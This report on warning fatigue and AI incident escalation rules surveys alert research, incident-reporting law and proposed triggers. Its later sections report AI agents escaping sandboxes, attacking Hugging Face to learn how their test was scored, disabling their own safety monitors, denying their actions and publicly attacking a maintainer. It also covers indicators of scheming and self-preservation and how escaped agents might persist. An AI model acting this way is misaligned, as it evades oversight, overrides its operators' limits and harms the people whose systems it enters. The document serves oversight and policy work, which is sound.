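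In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues repeatedly showed people security warnings while scanning their brains. Activity in visual processing areas dropped sharply on the second exposure and continued to fall after that. Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, found the same pattern over a five-day working week. Attention partly recovered from one day to the next when no warnings appeared, but not enough to offset the decline over the week, according to the researchers' account quoted in Boing Boing's *Eye tracking and fMRI confirm that we don't even perceive security warnings* (2018).

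People need less effort to recognise something familiar, so less activity in the brain's visual areas doesn't prove that they make worse decisions. *Tuning out security warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) therefore added a field experiment that recorded how people responded to permission warnings on their devices. Over three weeks, participants' adherence to the warnings fell substantially. Habituation has firmer support than the idea that people lose belief in warnings, because researchers have watched habituation develop in the same people over time and have seen their behaviour change with it.

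### Analysts who handle alerts all day

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed 20 and interviewed 21 practitioners from security operations centres, where analysts monitor networks and read alerts. The practitioners complained of very many false positives, but they attributed most of these to what the paper calls benign triggers, where the detector correctly finds the behaviour it was looking for but the behaviour has an innocent explanation. For example, an administrator who logs in to 40 servers in an hour looks much like an intruder.

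"99% False Positives", a study of security analysts, mainly shows that a "false positive" in a security centre is often like a near miss in a tornado survey, because the system worked as designed but the person who received the alert still wasted time on it. A more accurate detector would not remove these alerts. Analysts need to know what is normal on their own network, which the detector's maker usually doesn't know. The 99% reflects practitioners' perceptions rather than a measured rate, and the study did not test whether analysts with more false alarms miss more attacks.

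Many centres now use AI to sort alerts before a person sees them. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage* (Melissa Turcotte, François Labrèche and Serge-Olivier Paquette, 2025) describes a system that learns from analysts' past decisions and closes alerts it predicts they would dismiss. Over six months in a working centre, it cut the number of alerts analysts saw by 61%, with a false negative rate of 1.36%. If that rate is the share of real threats the system closed by mistake, a centre with 500 real threats a year would miss about seven.

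That may well be better than exhausted people would manage, but it's hard to compare the two. The three researchers work for a security company, and the figures come from its own system. A model trained on analysts' decisions also learns their errors. If analysts routinely dismissed a certain kind of attack, the model would too, and the false negative rate wouldn't count those misses because nobody had labelled the alerts as real. A tired analyst might still catch the next such attack on a better day, but the model would keep dismissing them until someone retrained it.

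Analysts seem to use general-purpose language models more cautiously. *LLMs in the SOC* (2025), by Ronal Singh, Shahroz Tariq and colleagues, examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts put to a language model over ten months. Most asked for help understanding technical data, such as computer commands, or writing clearly, and the analysts generally made the final judgement themselves. Using a model this way saves time on each alert without the risk that the model will hide one, but analysts still have just as many alerts to read.

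### Officials who hold back

There is much less evidence about reluctance to warn. WHO's caution over Ebola after the criticism of 2009 is one possible case, but the evidence is circumstantial. The National Weather Service is a clearer example of a change in behaviour, though not of the motive for it. Since 2012, it has put more emphasis on avoiding false tornado alarms. Lim and colleagues report that its false alarm ratio has fallen, along with the share of tornadoes it warns of and the notice it gives.

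The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that forecasters' skill had not changed, but that they were using "a higher threshold for warning". They had moved along the same ROC curve, issuing fewer false alarms but missing more tornadoes. This shows that concern about warning fatigue can make a service warn less, even though the evidence that the public suffers from such fatigue is mixed. It doesn't prove that individual forecasters were afraid of criticism, because the change was at least partly a deliberate policy.

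Fear of criticism can also lead officials to warn too much, as with the US colour-coded terrorism alert, which was never lowered to green, its lowest level. Whether officials warn too much or too little may depend largely on whether their last embarrassing error was a missed threat or a false alarm.

### What helps

Issuing fewer alerts is the most obvious remedy, and CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue* reports that Akhawe and Felt recommended it to browser designers. For tornadoes, Simmons and Sutter estimated that the national fall in the false alarm ratio between 1986 and 2004 had reduced deaths by 4% to 11%. But they also found that shorter notice causes about as many deaths as more false alarms do, so the service could not expect to save lives by raising its threshold if that meant missing more storms. Simmons still told The Christian Science Monitor that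 cutting false alarms had merit.

Varying a warning's appearance slows habituation. Anderson and colleagues designed a "polymorphic" warning, which looks different each time it appears, and found that people's attention to it declined much more slowly than to an unchanging one. Four variations were enough to sustain attention in the five-day study. In the three-week field experiment by Vance and colleagues, adherence to the varied warnings also fell much less and remained high. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) puts the gain from such changes at 20%. These changes don't make warnings more accurate, though, so they may simply draw attention to more false alarms.

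Stating a probability addresses lost belief, because a 30% forecast has not failed if nothing happens. Tornado research, like the road-salting experiment, gives some support for this. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two experiments comparing five ways of showing probabilities with the National Weather Service's plain outline of the warned area. People who saw probabilities understood the likelihood of a tornado better and trusted the warnings more. However, colour coding caused several misunderstandings, which should worry agencies that publish alert levels as colours without numbers.

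Explaining a false alarm afterwards takes little effort and sounds sensible, but none of these studies tested it. Trainor and colleagues point out that the National Weather Service has no official way to tell the public that a warning proved false, or why. The third of their respondents who thought of false alarms as unjustified might change their minds if they learned what forecasters had seen on the radar. But most people greatly underestimate how many warnings are false, and a notice after each false alarm would show them that false alarms are more common than they think.

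### From daily alerts to rare declarations

WHO has declared a PHEIC roughly once every two years since 2009. At that rate, people are very unlikely to habituate as they do over a week of screen warnings, especially since attention begins to recover overnight. Habituation may be more likely when an emergency stays in force for years. The polio PHEIC, declared in 2014, lasted more than a decade, and few people outside the field could have said whether it was still in force.

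People could still stop believing warnings, because a single memorable false alarm may affect how they judge the next one. The town of Carnation, in Washington State, lies below a dam owned by the city of Seattle, and the evacuation sirens there have repeatedly sounded by mistake. *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, in Nautilus, reports that the town declared a state of emergency after the system's sixth failure, in August 2023. It describes how the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time the alarm sounded and found that nobody else was coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. Waiting could be fatal, because a dam failure could send a 30-foot wave towards the town.

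Carnation's situation resembles a global emergency in that the threat is rare and catastrophic, and its residents had never seen a correct alarm that might have restored their belief in the siren. But WHO publishes its evidence when it declares an emergency, and governments employ specialists who can judge that evidence for themselves. Governments should therefore depend less on WHO's record than a family that hears only a siren depends on the siren's. Governments also have more to lose from a false alarm, since closing schools or buying vaccine is a far greater burden than spending an hour in a basement, so they may remember it for longer.

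The public may also remember such events differently from the official record. Someone who expected mass deaths from H1N1 in 2009 could reasonably remember the pandemic declaration as a false alarm, just as residents may remember a tornado warning as false when the tornado misses their street. People may therefore doubt a warning system even if few of its past alarms were strictly false.

Warning fatigue would be hard to measure for global warnings. The United States has about 1,200 tornadoes in an average year, and researchers with decades of records still disagree about how false alarms affect the public's response. The WHO has declared only about nine public health emergencies of international concern (PHEICs), over very different diseases, so a weak response to one of them could have many explanations. An agency that withholds a global warning to preserve public trust is relying on an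 effect that nobody has measured for such warnings.

The findings on habituation apply much more directly to the people who check reports before any such declaration. Like security analysts, health workers who must investigate every report of an unexplained death within 24 hours will see many false alarms, and so will people who review alerts about the behaviour of AI agents. They may dismiss a report of a real threat before it reaches an official who could declare an emergency.

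## Triggers that act before harm is confirmed in AI incident rules

Someone who has checked hundreds of harmless alerts may dismiss the one report that should have gone to a minister. A pre-harm trigger leaves less to that person's judgement. It names in advance the events they must escalate as soon as somebody observes them, without waiting for confirmed harm.

If a developer discovers a copy of its model's weights on a server outside its control, a pre-harm trigger requires it to report this at once, even if nobody has used the copy yet. A severity threshold would require a report only after the copy had done a set amount of damage, such as causing a death or a billion dollars in losses. If the developer's firewall had blocked the transfer, the event would be a near miss, in which something averts the harm at the last moment. A near-miss report helps other companies look for the same weakness,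 but it is less urgent because the immediate danger has passed.

The International Health Regulations already have a similar trigger. A government must notify WHO of even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by a wild virus, or human influenza caused by a new subtype, however mild the case. A mistaken notification does little harm because WHO's Director-General decides separately whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern.

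### The argument for acting early

In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Francesca Gomez and Caio Machado argue that a few kinds of AI incident should trigger an international response before harm occurs. They give three reasons: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody does, and no single party can see both the cause and the harm. Gomez led the research team at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, and Machado works at The Future Society, a non-profit.

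The premise about time is plausible for an escaped AI system. Gruetzemacher describes a brief "self-exfiltration window", in which a capable system has started to operate independently but still relies on computers that people can identify and switch off. Once it has spread to other machines, switching off those computers no longer stops it. Somani and colleagues likewise warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. Nobody knows how long the window would last, and it could be too short even for a rule that requires immediate reporting.

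Stolen weights are the clearest example of irreversibility, because the owner cannot recall a file that others have copied. The team suggests estimating the share of the damage that people could never undo, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. Officials would initially use the highest value consistent with the first reports, and lower it as they learned more. This makes them less likely to dismiss a serious incident too early, but much more likely to escalate, since first reports can seldom rule out a value close to 1. The premise requires severe harm to be likely as well as irreversible. That likelihood depends on the model, and stealing a weak one may do little damage beyond the loss to its owner.

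The premise about who can see what is the strongest, because it doesn't rely on a forecast. A developer may notice that its weights have been stolen but be unable to follow what the thief does with them. A hospital that later suffers a cyber attack sees the damage, but probably not which model the attacker used. In the earlier calculation about a growing threat, the reason for waiting was that two weeks of investigation would settle whether the threat was real. A developer that can't observe the harm would learn little in that time, so waiting would add risk for almost no benefit.

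### The objection about false alarms

Critics can reply that a rule that doesn't wait for harm will often raise false alarms. Suppose developers investigate 1,000 suspicious data transfers a year, one of which is a real theft of weights, and must report any case they cannot resolve within a day. If the unresolved cases are the theft and 5% of the harmless transfers, developers would send about 50 false alarms along with the one real alert, a predictive value of about 2%.

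Under the cost–loss rule, an alert with a 2% chance of being right is worth acting on if the action prevents a loss more than 50 times its cost. A confidential call to another government may well meet that condition. Disconnecting a large cloud provider would meet it only if the potential loss were enormous. The objection is therefore much stronger against a trigger that automatically starts a drastic response than against one that only shares information.

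Frequent false alarms could still weaken the rule over time, because developers tired of pointless reports might treat a case as resolved on thinner evidence. WHO similarly applied a stricter test to Ebola in 2014 than the treaty set. A narrow trigger tied to an event that staff can check, such as an unexplained copy of the weights on an outside server, would be harder to reinterpret than one based on "dangerous behaviour".

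### Eight criteria and three outcomes

Gomez and Machado describe eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response. Officials would work through them in order.

| | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did an AI system help to cause the incident? | Continue | Discard |
| 2 | Is the system within the scope of the rules? | Continue | Discard |
| 3 | Does the incident meet a pre-harm trigger? | Escalate | Continue |
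| 4 | Is it part of a wider pattern? | Assess the related incidents together | Assess it alone |
| 5 | Is the harm severe or catastrophic? | Escalate | Continue |
| 6 | Is international coordination needed to contain its spread or respond to it? | Escalate | Continue |
| 7 | Does irreversible harm have consequences in other countries? | Escalate | Continue |
| 8 | Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other AI systems may share? | Alert | Discard |

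Escalating an incident means calling for international coordination in investigating or responding to it. An alert warns other governments and developers without calling for a joint response. Discarding an incident rules out only international action, so a developer or national agency may still follow it up. The question about spread can also lead to an alert when harm is spreading across borders but is reversible and each country can contain it alone.

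Any one of three events meets the pre-harm trigger:

- An AI system has given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- The weights of a model that could significantly help people do harm have leaked, and nobody has confirmed that the leak is contained.
- The developer has no confirmed ability to intervene in, correct or shut down an AI system or a network of agents.

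In the last two cases, a lack of confirmation is enough to require escalation, so a developer can't put off a report by saying it has no proof of a lasting problem.

Two incidents form a pattern if they share a cause and occur close enough together. The team suggests a limit of about 30 days for a shared technical cause, such as the same model or software component. It suggests about 60 days for a similar use or group of users, and about 90 days for the same behaviour in different models, which takes longer to notice. Officials would then add up the harm from the related incidents and rate the total from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A rating of 4 or 5 would lead to escalation.

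### A test on ten incidents

The team applied the criteria to ten publicly reported incidents. The last column gives the main reason for each outcome.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's coding agent for espionage | Escalate | Severe harm to infrastructure in several countries |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people, up to about 6,700 an hour | Escalate | Harm in at least 12 jurisdictions |
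| Security researchers found an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
| Heavy chatbot use was linked to psychosis and suicidal thoughts | Escalate | Irreversible harm in many countries |
| An autonomous agent publicly attacked a software maintainer | Alert | Limited harm, but a warning about similar agents |
| Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
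| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military systems excluded |
| OpenAI allegedly did not tell police about violent chats before a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI was not a cause |
| Russian military intelligence used AI in an influence campaign | Escalate | Severe combined harm |
| A linked network planted propaganda for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Severe harm across borders |

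The case of the agent that attacked the software maintainer is the closest of the ten to rogue AI activity. In February 2026 the agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then researched him and published a blog post accusing him of bias. The team rated the harm at 2 or 3 because it affected one person's reputation. They found that the case did not meet the pre-harm trigger, since the agent had stayed within its usual software environment and its developer could still intervene.

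That last judgement is hard to reconcile with the facts, because nobody had identified the agent's operator or the model behind it. If the developer was unknown, no one could have confirmed that it could intervene, so the trigger as written arguably required immediate escalation. But an international response to one hostile blog post would have been excessive and an alert seems about right, so the trigger is probably worded too broadly. The team thought a sudden rise in such attacks could count as a pattern and lead to escalation even if each one did little harm.

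The test provides very little evidence of how well the pre-harm trigger works, because the trigger did not decide the outcome of any of the ten incidents. It applied only in some of the team's hypothetical variations, such as one in which an AI system had definitely helped to produce the ricin. The sample also contains no ordinary, harmless events, so it cannot show how many false alarms the criteria would produce. The ten incidents are not fully independent, because the network that planted propaganda was part of the Russian campaign.

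The same people chose the incidents, wrote the criteria and applied them, and they did not always apply them consistently. They discarded the Israeli case because it was military, although their proposal excludes no field of use. They also discarded the ricin plot, in which the role of AI was unknown, although their rules keep an incident open while that role is uncertain. The team acknowledges that other assessors might reach different answers, and recommends exercises with officials and developers. A better test would give the criteria to several groups who had not seen the team's answers and include some false reports among the cases.

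### What California and the EU require developers to report

The team also used the incidents to look for faults in existing law. Their full preprint, which has appeared under two titles, lists three design faults in one version and four in the other. The faults are requiring confirmed harm, judging each incident alone, using legal tests that are hard to apply quickly, and assuming every harm is a separate event.

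California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, has four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in specified harm such as death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
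- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the clause on deception requires a report before harm occurs. If an unknown thief steals a developer's model weights, the developer does not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident until it results in harm, which the developer may never learn about. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The law probably did not cover this break-in unless the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the clause describes.

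Developers must report these incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But the shorter deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition, so it does not make the theft of weights reportable.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, whereas California's definition of a catastrophe sets large minimum numbers. Only the fundamental rights category requires no physical or material harm, and it still requires someone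 to decide that the law was breached.

That decision shows why legal tests can be impractical in an emergency. An engineer who sees an AI agent reading private files at midnight can't quickly check its actions against every relevant EU obligation. The team recommends translating such tests beforehand into signs that a developer can measure. One sign could be the number of people whose files the agent opened. The EU's rules for computer failures at financial firms already use such figures, including more than 100,000 affected clients or more than 24 hours of disruption.

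The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further than the Act. Companies that sign it commit to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models, including stolen weights or a model copying out its own weights, within five days of learning about it. This is close to a pre-harm trigger, but five days is a long time for an escaped system, and companies that have not signed have made no such commitment.

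Judging each incident alone can also miss harm that adds up across many incidents. One fake image may do moderate harm to one person, while millions of them may do severe harm to a whole group. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a single incident, so it doesn't allow smaller ones to be added together. By contrast, the EU's financial rules require firms to combine computer failures that have the same cause.

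Some harms also have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure does not show that the chatbot caused their condition. But if it contributed, the harm would continue every week, and a rule that escalated it once would not respond again if it doubled. For continuing problems, the team prefers a tolerance, which is a pre-set limit on the problem's rate.

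### Seven indicators of loss of control

A list of reportable incidents is useful for deciding what to do about one event, but not for judging whether the general danger is growing. For that purpose, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose watching for seven indicators:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing other goals while appearing to follow instructions
- manipulation, such as exploiting vulnerable users or the system's own operators
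- deception, or systematically causing people to believe false things
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement
- unauthorised acquisition of resources, such as restricted data, higher permissions or human help
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal that worked in training but causes harm in a new situation
- drift, or a gradual loss of safe behaviour as a system remains in use

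The seven indicators are theoretical signs, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report documented cases, or "indications", of all of them in experiments, other research or systems in ordinary use. They also write that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control does not yet exist. The two statements are compatible because each indication is evidence of only one component of the danger. For example, a system can deceive its users without escaping their control.

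Some indicators suit pre-harm triggers better than others. Acquiring permissions without authority leaves a record that a security team can check within minutes. Scheming concerns a system's aims, which an observer must infer from its behaviour. Drift appears only when someone compares behaviour over weeks or months, so it needs regular measurement rather than an immediate report.

The warning scale that goes with the indicators requires no harm at its lower levels, so it can rise before anyone is hurt. The description of Level 4 lists widespread incidents in deployed systems, three or more indicators in one case, evidence of strategic concealment, and measurable harm, but it doesn't make clear whether all four must be present. If any one were enough, the case of the coding assistant that deleted a company's database in 2025 would suggest Level 4, because it caused measurable harm and can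 be read as showing three indicators. But it was an isolated incident, so it belongs at Level 2.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that loss of control should be a security priority even if the worst outcome has only a 5% probability. Under the cost–loss rule, a 5% probability easily justifies monitoring. It would justify shutting down large parts of the internet only if the shutdown were likely to work and the loss it prevented were at least 20 times larger than the damage it caused.

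### From an alert to an emergency response

None of these criteria specifies when governments should move from sharing information to an emergency response, the gap that Somani and colleagues identified in July 2025. They also found no consistent approach to escalation in AI companies' published safety frameworks. SB 53 has since made it mandatory to report certain incidents to a state office, but a report does not oblige anyone to start an emergency response.

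Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial incidents, in which an AI system works against its operators, from accidental ones, in which control is lost because systems interact too quickly or people depend on them too heavily. For accidental incidents he recommends circuit breakers, automatic measures that quickly disconnect systems and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors have automatic shutdown systems. He adds that if an AI circuit breaker fails, the system should end up disconnected.

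Circuit breakers suit pre-harm triggers well because a false alarm causes only a short interruption. For example, an agent that opens hundreds of unexpected network connections could lose its access automatically while someone checks the reason. But Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for drastic steps such as cutting off electricity, because a false positive would be so harmful. For those steps, he would require extremely high confidence and approval at the highest political level.

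For an adversarial system, he recommends that people authorise stronger measures in steps and keep each measure in place until they verify that the threat is gone. If they restore the network too early, a hidden copy could start again. The disruption from a false alarm would therefore last much longer than a circuit breaker's interruption, because proving that no copy exists anywhere is far harder than restarting a tripped system.

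Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework, and accepts that high confidence may be impossible to reach quickly. Gomez's team sets out which incidents to escalate but does not match them to particular responses. An official could use both approaches and still not know how much evidence would justify disconnecting a data centre.

### Who could declare an AI emergency

No official can declare an AI emergency that other countries have agreed to recognise, as WHO's Director-General can for disease outbreaks. A developer can shut down the models it runs, and a cloud company can cut off a customer. Presidents, governors and ministers could use their general emergency powers, and American agencies could treat a serious AI-driven attack as a significant cyber incident. California's Office of Emergency Services and the EU's AI Office receive incident reports, but neither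 can make an internationally recognised declaration.

Whoever made the decision would depend heavily on information from the developer. Its staff hold the records of what a model did, what permissions it had and how it behaved in earlier tests, and they are usually the first to see a dangerous event. They also have the least incentive to report it, because a report can bring fines, lawsuits and lost customers. A large developer that fails to report under SB 53 risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with what it might lose from a scandal.

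A company's private threshold can therefore determine whether anyone else gets a warning. Before the Canadian school shooting, OpenAI closed the attacker's account over violent activity but did not contact the police because the case did not meet its internal test for a credible and imminent risk. That decision concerned a dangerous user rather than a rogue AI system, but if a developer found an agent outside its authorised limits, its own staff would similarly decide whether the evidence was strong enough to tell the authorities.

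Public databases of AI incidents are a poor substitute for developers' reports. They rely mostly on news stories and volunteers, and often add an incident weeks or months after it happened. A monitor run by the OECD processes events within one to four days, but it cannot check whether the underlying news reports are accurate. None of these sources would probably reveal a theft of model weights if the victim kept it secret.

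Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting, create channels for disclosure and protect employees who report dangers. SB 53 gives some employees of AI developers this protection. Employee reports give officials a second source of information if managers say nothing, although an employee may not know what other teams have seen. Somani and colleagues also call for regular exercises, which could show whether a warning would reach someone with the authority to act on it.

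Arrangements for governments to warn each other are at an even earlier stage. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents, alongside a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments planned their next exchange for November at the latest. The channel could let one government warn the other within hours, but its value will depend on whether they agree which incidents to report and whether their developers tell them in time.

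## When a rise in rogue AI activity should trigger escalation

Reports of rogue AI activity increased a great deal during 2026. Whether such an increase should trigger escalation depends on its cause. Agents may be breaking their limits more often, more agents may be running, people may be searching harder for misbehaviour, or companies may be disclosing old incidents. Only the first two mean that the danger has grown, though the others may reveal danger that was already there.

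### What the counts measure

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs the best-known count. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) draws on screenshots and transcripts posted on X of AI systems that seemed to pursue aims their users had not set, or to conceal what they were doing. It counts 65 separate incidents in the month from 12 October 2025 and 319 in the month to 12 March 2026, a 4.9-fold increase. Posts on the subject rose only 1.7-fold over the same period, so more talk about misbehaving AI can't explain the whole increase.

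Incidents roughly tripled relative to the number of posts, but wider use of agents might explain this remaining rise. If three times as many people on X were letting agents run commands on their computers by March, each agent may have been no more likely to cause an incident than before. Shaffer Shane and colleagues had no count of agents in use. They also relied on an AI model to score the posts, and they found no catastrophic incidents.

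The centre later recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly double the June figure, according to OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). But the comparison with June is misleading. 0dev's *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents* gives the July figure as 306, slightly below the 319 of February and March. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* gives the centre's rate for the 30 days to 7 August as 11.3 incidents a day, 8% above the earlier peak of 10.5 in March. Most of the July surge was therefore a return to the spring level.

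The number of known incidents also rises when developers search harder for them. After OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, which belonged to three incidents, Claude models had entered real organisations' systems (IST, *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, 2026). The earliest dated from April. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes, according to an Axios report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. More old cases were therefore likely to surface, however agents behaved that autumn.

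A company may also know about an episode and not publish it. In September, outside researchers found about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a dormant German wiki. OpenAI then admitted that it had not disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Its explanation, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, was that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

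There is some evidence of a real change in behaviour. In July OpenAI described a model that spent an hour getting round a restriction to publish its work. Earlier models had given up when they faced the same obstacle, so neither heavier use nor better reporting explains the difference.

### The incidents of 2026, by event and by disclosure

The largest incident began on 8 July, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six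 days at OpenAI and examined events only up to 13 July.

Anthropic, Google and Meta blamed their incidents on tests that people had wrongly left connected to the internet (Tom's Guide, *AI agents are going rogue*). Google's incident happened in May, and an OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare statistics portal in June (Tribune Online, *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*). Australia was still investigating at the end of September because the agent had read non-public files and written files to a government server (YAC News, *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents*, 2026).

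Several incidents have followed since October. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* describes two OpenAI coding agents, one of which denied what it had done. Trajectory Labs researchers gave about 40 agents an impossible task and told them never to give up, and the agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this, according to andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*. WorkOS, a software company, announced a data breach and then heard from a security researcher that an escaped test agent had caused it (Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026)).

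| Incident | Date of event, 2026 | Date of disclosure, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | April to July | 30 July |
| A Gemini model enters three companies' systems | May | Probably after 20 September |
| An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | June | By 30 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 8–13 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's role) |
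| Agents act without authority in UK AI Security Institute tests | By early August | 4 August |
| A Meta model alters another company's systems | By August | August |
| OpenAI agents disable monitoring | 3 and 6 October | By 22 October |
| Agents probe Epoch AI's website | 20 October | 16 November |
| An agent takes WorkOS customer records | 25–30 October | 2 November (the breach), 6 November (the agent's role) |
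| An OpenAI agent writes scripts to copy email secretly, but does not run them | A few weeks before disclosure | 18 November |

Google's disclosure date is inferred. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) covered OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta on 20 September but not Google.

The trend depends on which date one uses. The next table counts each row above once, by when it began or when the public first heard of it. The counts are based on the assumption that the Meta and UK events happened in the summer and that Google disclosed its case in September.

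| Period | Incidents that began | Incidents that became public |
|---|---|---|
| April–June | 3 | 0 |
| July–September | 3 | 6 |
| October–November | 4 | 4 |

Counted by disclosure date, rogue AI incidents first appear in July and then stay at about two a month. Counted by event date, they run at about one a month until September and then at two. Even that doubling is weak evidence of a real increase, because a steady rate of one a month would produce four or more incidents in two months about one time in seven. The last row may also be missing autumn incidents that people have not yet discovered or disclosed. Epidemiologists face the same problem with the latest days of an epidemic curve.

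The number of incidents also depends on how an incident is defined. Tom's Guide reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them, and each case could count as a separate incident. The attack on Hugging Face could count as one incident, as 700 (one per agent) or as about 17,600 (one per action in Hugging Face's reconstruction).

### Setting a tolerance

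Banks expect some fraud every month and escalate only when losses pass a set limit, or tolerance. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI developers first agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously, and only then set tolerances. A tolerance could apply to a sudden spike above the baseline or to a smaller increase that lasts.

For rogue AI, a tolerance could limit unauthorised actions per 100,000 runs or per 100,000 hours of agent activity. Hours would be better if runs get longer, because an agent that works for a week has more opportunities to exceed its authority than one that works for five minutes.

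Two sets of tests show how hard it is to choose a baseline. Anthropic's review found about 4 affected runs per 100,000. In the UK study that Cross describes, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (8%). The UK rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, probably in large part because the UK testers allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. Neither figure is a reasonable baseline for agents in ordinary use.

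There is no public baseline for ordinary use, because developers hold the records of how many agents run and for how long. Gomez and colleagues add that there are still too few recorded incidents to establish a normal rate, and that developers would probably have to pool their data. If each developer sets its own baseline instead, a company whose agents often misbehave can treat that misbehavior as normal.

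A CUSUM rule that doesn't adjust for the number of agent runs would trigger an alert just because agents had become more popular. Suppose a developer usually sees 4 incidents a month and uses an allowance k of 2 and a threshold h of 5. Over four months, its runs increase from 100,000 to 150,000, 200,000 and 300,000, and its incidents from 4 to 6, 8 and 12. The rate of incidents per run hasn't changed, but the monthly scores are 0, 0, 2 and 8, which triggers an alert in the fourth month. If the developer subtracts the number of incidents expected for each month's runs instead of a fixed 4, the score stays at zero. If the rate had doubled in the third month, producing 16 incidents, the adjusted score would have risen to 6 and triggered an alert that month.

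The developer also has to keep its search effort constant, for example by reviewing the same number of randomly chosen runs each month. If it reviewed 141,006 runs a month and usually found six unauthorised ones, an alert threshold of 12 would produce a false alarm about once every four years. If the rate doubled, the count would reach the threshold in any given month only about half the time. These figures assume that the runs are independent, but Anthropic's six belonged to three incidents, so false alarms would be more common in practice.

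### Escapes and self-sustaining populations

Even a real rise in escapes does not necessarily mean that the population of escaped agents is sustaining itself. The number of agents at large is roughly the number that escape each day multiplied by the number of days each survives. If ten escape a day and operators stop each within an hour, there are usually none at large. If each survives for 60 days, there are about 600. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts scenarios by severity and by persistence, which it defines as how hard it is to interrupt the harm.

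Copying can make the population larger. Let R be the average number of new copies that each copy makes before someone stops it. If R is below 1, one escape leads on average to 1/(1 − R) agents in total, which is two for an R of 0.5 and ten for an R of 0.9. Preventing escapes would then shrink the whole population. If R is above 1, the population can keep growing even if no more agents escape.

Three observations would point to a self-sustaining population:

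- copies still running after their operator has shut down everything it controls
- more than one new copy, on average, for each existing copy
- agents that buy or steal the computing power they run on

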